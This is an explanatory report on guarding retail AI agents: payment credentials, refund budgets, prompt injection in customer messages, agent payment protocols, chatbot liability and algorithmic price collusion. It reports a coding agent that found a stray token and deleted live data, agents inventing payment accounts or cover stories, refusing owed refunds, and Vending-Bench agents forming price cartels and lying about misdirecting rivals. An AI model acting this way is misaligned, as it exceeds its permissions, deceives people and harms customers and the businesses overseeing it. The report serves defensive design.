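Repeated payments often happen when an agent requests a payment, such as a refund, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent tries again. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the payment system carry out only the first request with that reference. The reference should come from the order or invoice, because if the agent creates a new one for its second attempt, the system could pay twice.

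### What the PocketOS token allowed

A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The incident did not involve retail pricing, but it exposed a weakness common to any system that relies on credentials. The agent was working in a test environment when it went looking for a token, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The founder had created that token to add and remove web domains, as Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and did not know that it could also delete the company's live data.

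Crane and the hosting company, Railway, disagree about the cause. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that tokens could already be limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the set-up process did not make this option obvious. Both can be right, because workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. A retailer needs both kinds of limit, because a token that works only for the British shop could still change every British supplier's bank details.

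Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both. A shop has a similar gap in its protection if its refund screen requires a manager's approval but the interface that its agent calls does not.

The token gave no access to Stripe, which processed PocketOS's payments. Crane used Stripe's records to help customers reconstruct their bookings. If one credential had given access to both systems, the agent could have destroyed those records too.

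### Least privilege, step by step

Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the access its task requires. To apply it, the retailer starts by giving every agent its own identity. If the refund agent logs in as an employee, it can do everything that employee can, and the records don't show which of them issued a refund. Separate identities also let staff cut off one agent without stopping the others.

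Each credential should allow one kind of action. The refund agent's credential only lets it refund an existing order to the card used to pay for it. An agent that collects money should only be able to send payment links that the payment system creates. This prevents it from directing customers to an account it made up, as the agent in Project Vend did.

Credentials should also expire. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. If the refund agent's credential lasts an hour and the shop's login system renews it automatically, a copy left in a file overnight won't work in the morning. The shop still needs a way to cancel a credential immediately, because an hour is long enough to do a lot of damage.

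Railway now offers AI tools a connection with short-lived tokens, a choice of projects and a fixed set of operations. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted operation on the wrong project or at the wrong time.

Spending limits have to cover both single payments and daily totals. A limit of $500 per payment would still allow a hundred payments of $499, or $49,900 in total. A daily limit alone would let the agent spend the whole day's money on one mistaken payment.

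The last step is to keep a list of approved payees. A person approves each supplier and its bank account, and the agent can only choose suppliers from the list. The payment program takes the account number from the list, so even a convincing email cannot redirect a payment to a different account.

### Who releases a payment

Whoever proposes a payment should not be able to release it, a rule accountants call separation of duties. In the example shop, the agent can read an invoice and propose a payment, giving the supplier, order number and amount. A separate program then compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's count of the delivery. If the shop ordered 12 kettles for $204 but the supplier bills it $2,448 for 12 cases of 12, the program holds the payment.

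Checking an invoice against the order and delivery records gives no protection if the same agent wrote all the records. An agent that can add a supplier, place an order and confirm the delivery can make a fake invoice match, whether because someone deceived it or because it confused two suppliers. The shop should therefore have people approve suppliers and count deliveries.

It should also be wary of letting a second agent release payments, since the supervising agent in Project Vend proved too lenient.

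A misdirected payment may be lost entirely, whereas a shop can usually sell surplus stock for something. The example shop therefore requires a person to approve any payment above $4,800. It makes $102,000 of purchases a day, so if its invoices average $5,000, it receives about 20 a day, and one person can release all the payments. A chain with thousands of invoices a day could let the comparison program release payments for matching invoices if the receiving account has not changed recently, and leave the rest to its staff.

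### A refund budget for the example shop

Suppose the example shop's average order is worth $40, so that its daily revenue of $150,000 comes from 3,750 orders. If 2% of them lead to a refund, the agent issues 75 refunds a day, worth $3,000. The shop could set these limits:

| Limit | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Each order | One refund, of no more than the customer paid and at most $100 | A person decides |
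| Any 60 minutes | $800 | The payment system blocks the agent until a person restores its access |
| Any 24 hours | $4,800 | The payment system blocks the agent until a person restores its access |

These limits leave room for ordinary business. Even if a fifth of the day's refunds came in one hour, they would total $600. After Christmas, when many people return presents, a person can raise the limits until a fixed date.

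If the agent suddenly starts refunding everyone who asks, the shop loses at most $800 before the hourly limit stops it. A slower fault can stay below that limit, but it needs at least five hours to reach $4,800, the most the shop can lose before the agent stops. The loss would usually be lower, because some refunds are justified and some returned goods can be resold. If the item can be resold, a $40 refund costs the shop only its $12.80 gross profit, plus handling.

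The refund total must always cover the previous 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, the agent could refund $4,800 during the evening and another $4,800 by early morning, losing $9,600 in about half a day.

Improper refunds that continue for weeks can lose the shop more money than a sudden failure. On a normal day the agent issues $3,000 of proper refunds, and it could issue another $1,800 of improper ones without triggering either limit. Over 30 days the shop could lose $54,000 this way. Someone should therefore compare the refund total with the usual level at least every two days, since the loss would reach $5,400 on the third day.

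Store credit and free goods should count towards the same budget. With separate limits, an agent that gives away too much might just switch from one kind of gift to another, as happened in Project Vend.

### Instructions hidden in incoming text

An agent that handles refunds or invoices has to read text from strangers, and it may follow an instruction planted in a complaint, an email or a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Better training and filters make the attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings and needs only one to work.

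The payment system must enforce the limits, because it does not read the messages that can mislead the agent. If a message leads the agent to request a $900 refund on a $40 order, the payment system rejects the request because the customer paid only $40. But this check fails if it relies on what the agent reports. For example, if the system accepts a box marked "manager approved", a message can lead the agent to tick it, so the manager must approve the refund from their own login.

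The shop can also withhold the refund credential from the agent that reads customer messages. That agent passes only an order number and a reason from a fixed list to a separate program, which holds the credential and checks both against the order. A customer can still falsely claim that a kettle is broken, but cannot give instructions to the program that issues refunds.

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) test whether payment systems stay secure if the agent alters amounts, repeats requests or chooses the wrong service, regardless of why it does so. This is a sensible standard for retailers too, because a confused agent and a manipulated one can send the same request.

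### How a shopper's agent proves it may pay

Several new protocols let an agent prove that somebody authorised it to pay. They mainly cover agents that buy for shoppers, so the retailer checks the proof. They do not settle who is liable when such an agent buys the wrong thing.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on digital signatures, which show who approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose a shopper wants an agent to buy a kettle for no more than $30 without asking again. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase takes these steps:

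1. The shopper signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They contain the shopper's conditions, which can include a budget and a choice of cards, according to AP2, and they identify the agent's own signing key.
2. The agent finds a kettle at the example shop, and the shop signs a checkout that lists it at $25.
3. The agent signs two further mandates for that exact checkout.
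4. The company that supplies the shopper's payment details checks the payment mandates and issues a credential for the purchase.
5. The shop checks the purchase mandates against its own checkout and the shopper's conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that checkout, and the shop and processor return signed receipts.

The process is simpler when the shopper is present, because the shopper sees the final checkout and signs it directly. Ordinary code must make all the checks, even at a company that otherwise uses language models. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of the purchase, requires a shop that has agreed to use AP2 for a session to refuse any order without a signed purchase mandate.

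OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) leaves the checkout with the merchant and gives the agent a payment token. According to Jiang and colleagues, the token is limited to a specific amount, currency, merchant and checkout session, and has an expiry time. These limits apply the principle of least privilege to a single purchase, so a thief who stole the token for a $25 kettle could not spend it at another shop.

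The card networks concentrate on identifying the agent. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its request and the merchant checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa explains to developers. VentureBeat reported that the merchant can look the agent up in Visa's registry of approved agents, and that the request can also show whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how each signature includes an expiry time and a single-use value to stop anyone from copying a request and sending it again.

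Mastercard's Agent Pay checks that the buyer authorised the agent, and its Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on them. This makes a common standard more likely, but it also means the details will probably change.

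### What the signatures leave unproved

A valid signature does not show that the agent made a good choice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 guarantees that the cryptography is correct, but not that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. An agent misled by a fake review can buy a bad kettle even though every signature is valid.

A signature also does not protect the shop from its own errors. If a faulty repricer sets the kettle's price at $2.50, the shop signs a checkout at that price, which gives the shopper strong evidence of the offer. AP2 allows the parties to use mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute but leaves the procedure for resolving it to others.

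AP2 also instructs agents not to reuse an open authorisation for a second purchase unless the first merchant has rejected it. This rule is weaker than the others because it relies on the agent to comply, and the specification describes the agent as a potential attacker. A single merchant presumably cannot see whether the agent has already used the authorisation elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in four protocols. They built a formal model of each and used a program to search for sequences of permitted steps that break a security rule. They found 40 previously undocumented gaps, including ten in AP2 and five in ACP. In one, AP2's software accepted the wrong merchant because its identification number was blank and its name and website matched those of the right merchant. In another, a version of ACP for AI tools did not require the unique reference that prevents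 repeated payments, although the ordinary web version did.

The gaps are a good reason for a retailer to keep its own checks, such as refusing a second payment for the same order even when the protocol would allow it. They do not prove that criminals can steal from a live shop, since the shop or its payment processor may have further checks.

### How many shoppers use them

Very few purchases depend on these protocols so far. In late October 2026, Visa had almost 50 live AI partners, but its chief executive called the business "very small" (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value. At those rates, the example shop would receive 15 orders a day from agents, worth $300 in total.

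The best-known attempt to sell inside a chatbot did poorly. OpenAI announced Instant Checkout for ChatGPT in September 2025 and was scaling it back by March 2026. Around that time, only about a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants were selling through AI tools, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* (2026). Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that Walmart's shoppers bought products inside ChatGPT about a third as often as products that required a click to its own site. Walmart attributed this to customers wanting to combine everything in one order, a problem that better signatures would not solve.

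Payment companies are still investing. Visa (2026) announced that over 175 card issuers and more than 140 merchants, payment firms and other businesses had joined a programme to test purchases by agents. Kular reports in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agentic payments* that OpenAI has launched a wallet for such payments. AP2 added support for purchases with no person present in a version that still has a pre-release number, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

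Use is heavier outside retail. Jiang and colleagues cite a report of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days on x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for online data and services. The figure comes from x402 itself and does not show how much money changed hands.

Visa expects automatic payment of invoices between businesses to be among the first uses to succeed commercially. If Visa is right, retailers may need these protocols for their own purchasing agents before many shoppers use agents. A token restricted to one supplier, one amount and a short period would suit these payments well, provided the agent proposing the payment cannot issue itself the token.

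## Controlling what the agent promises customers

A retailer can control every payment its agent makes and still owe money because of what the agent told a customer. If a customer asks the example shop's service agent about a $25 kettle, the agent might quote $20, offer 25% off, promise a refund, or say the shop accepts returns for 90 days when the limit is 30. Each answer changes what the customer expects to pay or get back, so a customer-service agent is also a pricing system, even if it has no access to the price record.

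The limits on bulk price changes don't cover what the agent promises customers in chat, because its messages go straight to them. One wrong answer may cost only a few dollars, but an agent that has misread the returns policy will probably give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a promise of this kind, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns airline tickets. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket date. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline does not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt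 bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides never agreed on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, and it relied on the terms of its tariff, which is its contract with passengers.

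Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. The airline's main argument implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the website and that the company is responsible for everything on it. The airline could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another, and it never gave the tribunal a copy of the tariff.

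Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The fares and charges in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so Rivers seems to have made two C$10 errors in the airline's favour.

The case carries little legal weight. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court. In an email to other legal scholars (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, and a company that produced its contract might do better, but it would still struggle to argue that a chatbot is responsible for its own statements. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law, which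 already held companies liable for their pre-programmed tools.

The requirement of reasonable reliance also limits what a customer can claim. Moffatt believed a plausible answer to an honest question. A customer who spent an hour talking an agent into selling a kettle for $1 would find it much harder to show that relying on that price was reasonable.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since taken a similar position. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The agent must answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, and its refund decisions must follow both the law and the shop's own policy. The CMA also expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's conversations and any complaints regularly.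 The guidance is only the regulator's reading of the law, but a business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For the example shop, the maximum would be about $5.5 million, or 114 days' gross profit.

### Succeeding every time

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, publishes τ-bench, a family of tests that measure how reliably an agent handles such conversations. The retail tasks involve orders, returns, exchanges and account changes, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). A second language model plays a customer with a personal history and a goal, and the agent talks to it and uses tools to look up and change records.

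The tests' strictest measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that the agent completes on every one of k attempts. It matters to a shop because many customers bring the same problem, and each of them needs the right answer. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

**pass^k = pᵏ**

| Success on one attempt | On all four | On all eight |
|---|---|---|
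| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

Some tasks are harder than others, so real attempts are not independent in this way. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 2% on all eight. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and rarely succeeded on others.

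Scores have since risen. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely exceed 80% on one attempt in the retail, airline and telecom versions. A shop could still see many failures. If one in ten of the example shop's 3,750 daily orders led to a conversation, an agent that handled 90% of those conversations correctly would get about 38 wrong every day.

Two agents with similar success rates can differ in predictability. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* scores agents on whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. The most accurate agent succeeded 83.1% of the time and scored 0.77 for consistency, while another succeeded 78.5% of the time but scored only 0.50. The second would be harder to manage, because staff could not predict which requests to keep from it. An agent can also be consistently wrong. One scored 0.69 for consistency but succeeded only 32.1% of the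 time.

Princeton HAL used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because the other 24 had faults. In some, the answer key required the agent to break the policy. Sierra included many corrections in τ³-bench, which it released in March 2026. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) had three language models check the newer tasks. They found no faults in the airline tasks but gave the retail tasks 0.92 out of 1, so a small difference between two retail scores may come from the test rather than the agents.

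A harder version, set in a bank, makes the agent find the policy in about 700 documents, much as a shop's agent might have to search years of help pages. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the best set-up completed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Even when the researchers supplied the right documents, the best agent completed only 39.7%. GPT-5.5 later completed 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four, according to Sierra. A better search tool will therefore not be enough if the agent then applies the policy wrongly.

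None of these scores directly measures false promises. In the banking version, an attempt succeeds if the database ends in the correct state (*Learning on the Job*, 2026), so an agent could mislead the customer and still pass. Air Canada's chatbot caused harm without changing any records. A shop should therefore also test what its agent tells customers. It should test phone agents separately, since Sierra found that voice agents do worse than text ones, often because they mishear the name or email address that identifies the customer.

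### When shoppers send their own agents

Some customers now have agents that will bargain for them. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes how Meta's Muse offered to phone an internet provider and ask for a lower bill. Such an agent can easily rephrase a request for a discount a hundred times. If the shop's agent refuses 99% of improper requests, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives in at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

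Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents represent both the buyer and the seller. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then traded belongings for them on the office messaging system, without asking them to approve any deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees exchanged goods according to the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents made in one of the all-Opus markets.

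For the same item, an agent running Opus, the stronger model, received an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet the employees rated both models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results.

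These figures don't predict what a shop would lose, because the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and second-hand goods have no list price. Anthropic also warns that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate the effect of their bargaining. But if shoppers' agents could get the same 12% discount ($2.45 ÷ $20.05) on a $25 kettle, the example shop would lose about $3.05 of its $8 gross profit on each sale. Customers with weaker agents would pay more for the same kettle and might never find out. A shop can avoid both problems by not letting its agent negotiate prices.

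### Who pays for a shopper's agent's mistake

One employee's agent in Project Deal bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Under the *Terms & Conditions* (2026) of Target, the American chain, a shopper can let an approved agent sign in, place orders and start returns, within limits the shopper sets. Anything the agent does within those permissions counts as the shopper's own action, so the shopper would be responsible for a purchase like the snowboard. The shopper must also review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised. Target prohibits agents it has not approved.

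Target's return policy and the law limit these consequences. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a spokesperson, customers could still return these purchases under the usual policy. A shopper who notices the mistake in time may therefore only have to send the snowboard back. Target also considers the applicable law when it judges a dispute, and no shop's terms can override mandatory legal rights.

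| Error | Position under Target's terms | What may change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong product within its permissions | The shopper is responsible | The returns policy, or a legal right to cancel |
| The agent exceeds its permissions | Target examines the permissions and other evidence | Legal protection against unauthorised payments |
| The product is faulty | The section on agents does not cover this | Legal rights over faulty goods |
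| The shop gave the agent a wrong price or policy | The section on agents does not cover this | Laws against misleading customers |

The answer also depends on the country. British shoppers can cancel most online purchases within a set period if they change their minds, but American federal law gives shoppers no general right to do so. The federal law does limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges, usually to $50, but that protection may not cover a mistaken purchase by an agent that the cardholder authorised to buy.

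Contract and consumer law already apply to agents that trade on people's behalf, so Anthropic's claim that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. But how these laws divide the cost of an agent's mistake is unsettled, and Mastercard says it is still working on that question with its partners. Public rulings may come slowly in America because many companies' terms, including Target's, send most disputes to private arbitration.

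### Rules for quotes and discounts

The controls below are recommended practice, and no trial has compared shops with and without them. The most important control is to keep the agent from writing prices itself. Instead, it passes the product number to a separate program, which reads the current price from the price record and puts it into the message. The program also blocks any message that contains an amount of money from another source. It should apply the same check to words such as "half price" and "free", because the agent could otherwise promise a discount without writing a number.

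This doesn't prevent every wrong quote. The agent may look up the wrong kettle, so the message should include the product's name and picture. If the price record itself is wrong, the agent will repeat the error, which is another reason for price floors.

Policies need a single source too. Air Canada's chatbot and web page gave opposite rules, which could not have happened if both had displayed the same approved text. Ordinary code should also apply the rule for common questions. If a customer asks whether it is too late to return a kettle, the program can take the delivery date from the order, add 30 days and give the agent the deadline. The program should then check for exceptions, such as a fault, that give the customer longer.

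Discounts should come from a list that only staff can change. The example shop might allow $5 off after a late delivery and 10% off a first order. The agent chooses a discount, and the program checks the delivery date or the customer's order history before it issues a single-use code. The list has to be a hard limit because discount codes returned so quickly in Project Vend.

The program must also check the final price, because permitted discounts can add up. If a kettle is already 10% off and a customer uses a 25% code, the price falls to $16.88, which is below its $17 cost. The simplest rule is to allow one discount per order and then apply the price floor.

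A shopper's agent should get the same prices and discounts as a person, after the same checks. The shop should not rely on what the agent claims about its owner. In Project Deal, one agent invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

### Written confirmation, staff and complaints

Before the customer pays, the shop should send or display a written confirmation of the product, the final price, any discount and the last day for returns, so that a customer who expected something else can object in time. These details should come from the shop's records. The confirmation may not excuse an earlier wrong answer, just as Air Canada's link to the correct rule didn't excuse its chatbot's mistake. The shop should also keep a copy of every conversation. Moffatt, the Air Canada customer, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a shop without its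 own copy would have to rely on the customer's.

Customers need an easy way to reach a person. The agent should hand over the conversation when the customer asks, when it can't find a rule that fits, or when the customer disputes a refusal. The last case matters because an agent told to maximise profit may refuse refunds it should pay, as one did in a simulated vending business. If a tenth of the shop's 375 daily conversations went to staff and each took ten minutes, one employee could handle them in a little over six hours.

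Complaints can reveal a wrong promise that the checks missed. Staff should keep a separate count of customers who say the agent told them something different, because a rise in these complaints is easy to miss among those about late or broken goods. If a shop normally gets two such complaints a day and they arrive independently, six or more will come in one day by chance about once every two months, so six in a day is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A single complaint with a screenshot is enough reason to start looking for other customers who got the same answer.

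However, a large share of errors never lead to a complaint. Many customers never learn that an answer was wrong, and in Project Deal, the employees with weaker agents thought their deals were fair. Customers also don't complain when a discount is too generous, so the shop has to track its total discounts, as it does with refunds.

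## Checking for price coordination between competitors

Price coordination means that competitors keep prices above the competitive level, either by agreement or because each has learned not to undercut the others. A shop may not notice the problem, because its profits go up, and customers seldom complain about a high price when every other shop charges the same.

| Route to higher prices | What happens | Main evidence |
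|---|---|---|
| Agreement in messages | Agents write to each other and promise not to undercut | Simulated vending machines |
| Learned restraint | Each program learns that a price cut starts a price war | Simulations and, less directly, German petrol stations |
| A shared pricing supplier | Rivals give one company their private data and follow its recommendations | Court cases about American rents |

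The two programs that raised a textbook's price to $23.7 million did not coordinate in any of these ways. Each set its price as a multiple of the other's, and nobody gained.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose the example shop and one rival sell the same $17 kettle, and each can charge $25 or $23. At $25 each, they sell ten kettles a day apiece. At $23 each, they sell eleven apiece. If only one of them charges $23, it sells twenty and the other sells one. The table gives daily gross profit, with the shop's figure first:

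| | Rival charges $25 | Rival charges $23 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $25 | $80 and $80 | $8 and $120 |
| Shop charges $23 | $120 and $8 | $66 and $66 |

On any single day, the shop earns more by charging $23, whatever the rival does. If both shops reason this way, each earns $66 and customers pay the lower price.

The result changes if the rival responds. A cut on Monday earns the shop an extra $40. If the rival then also charges $23, the shop earns $14 a day less than it did before, and after three such days it has lost more than it gained. If the rival never goes back to $25, the cut is a mistake whenever:

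**80 ÷ (1 − δ) > 120 + 66 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)**

Here δ is the value the shop places today on a dollar of tomorrow's profit. The condition holds when δ is above 0.74, and any normal business values tomorrow's dollar at almost a full dollar. Two shops can therefore keep the price at $25 without communicating, as long as each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

Fast repricing strengthens this effect. If a rival checks prices once a week, the shop could gain $280 before the rival reacts, but a program that reacts within an hour cuts that gain to less than $2.

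### Programs that learned to retaliate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover this strategy. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the profit from each price in each situation, trying prices at random at first and gradually settling on the best. Two simulated firms each used a program to choose among 15 prices each round. The programs could see only the previous round's prices, and were given no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

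The programs usually ended with prices well above the competitive level. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, they earned between 70% and 90% in most versions. They earned 85% in the main version, but this fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both gradually returned to the old price over the following rounds. This showed that the programs had learned to punish a price cut temporarily.

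The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for stations that abruptly began to behave in ways typical of software, such as changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals. Stations that do badly may be more likely to buy software, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station adopted it.

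Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. In a 2020 version of the paper, that increase was 28% and began about a year after adoption. At the example shop, a 28% rise in an $8 margin would bring the price to $27.24.

The comparison with isolated stations is persuasive, because software that only forecast demand better should have raised margins there too. The delay fits the theory that the programs had to learn. But the researchers could not see the software, and competing stations may have bought it from the same company. Margins may therefore have risen because the stations shared a supplier, rather than because the programs learned not to undercut each other.

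Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each round, an agent received its cost, the recent history of prices and sales, and notes it had written for itself. The agents could not exchange messages. They were given one of two sets of instructions, both of which told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One set stressed that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more.

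In 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of the two sets of instructions, agents charged prices above the competitive level. Agents given the first set charged more than those given the second, and wrote more about avoiding price wars. The difference between the two sets looks harmless, and a manager could easily write either.

### How far the objections go

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs took about 850,000 rounds to learn in a typical experiment. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Costs and competitors would change long before then. Q-learning programs are therefore unlikely to start colluding soon after a shop installs them, unless a vendor has trained them in a simulation first. Learning time is much less of an obstacle for language models, which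 start with what they learned about pricing in training and needed only a few hundred rounds.

The markets were also very simple, with a few similar sellers, steady demand and one product each, whereas the example shop has 20,000 products and rivals with different costs. Small changes in a program's design can also greatly affect prices. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while programs that also worked out what their other prices would have earned came close to competing. Abada and Lambin (2023) traced some apparent collusion to programs that stopped experimenting too early.

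More recent work finds that pricing agents can raise prices together, but that some differences between sellers weaken the effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues had language-model agents set prices against each other. Identical agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent gave less weight to future profit than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Adding sellers also reduced the increase, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not, because the smaller one tended to follow the larger one. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds in theory that even one seller who sets prices by hand can pull the others' prices down.

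*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves by contrast that prices can rise well above the competitive level even when no seller threatens another. Each seller's behavior is reasonable by itself. One uses a standard learning program that adapts to its competitor's prices, and the other chooses a pattern of prices that never reacts to its competitor's.

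Learned restraint is therefore most likely where two or three sellers with similar software compete over the same product and see each other's prices immediately. Some of the example shop's kettles may fit that description, but a product with thirty sellers probably doesn't. None of these studies gives the share of retail prices that are too high for this reason.

### Vending machines with an inbox

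Agents that can write to each other can propose not to undercut each other's prices, so they don't need to learn this restraint by trial and error. Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of its vending machine simulation.

In the solo version, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate, stock the machine, set prices and answer complaints. Under its instructions, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* prints, profit is the primary goal and the agent will be judged "solely" on its year-end bank balance. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Arena instructions that also include a threat to shut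 down less profitable agents.

The agents can complain to a management address, but every message gets the same automated reply and no one ever intervenes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) compares this to a company whose reporting channel has no effect.

The same article reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a record $11,182 in a year of "competitive" operation. That was its average in the solo test, where it had no rivals to collude with. In the Arena it came second. TechFeed gives the balances for that round, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives those for the next one:

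| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Rivals in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |

Unlike a solo score, an Arena score depends on a model's opponents as well as on how well it runs a business. Opus 5.5 has a higher Arena balance than Opus 5 and a lower solo score, but the two faced different opponents, so the Arena figures can't show which competes better.

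### Pacts, broken truces and unpaid refunds

The Arena's first widely reported cartel involved Claude Opus 4.6. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent agreed on prices with its rivals, bottled water rose to $3, and the agent congratulated itself on its coordination. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

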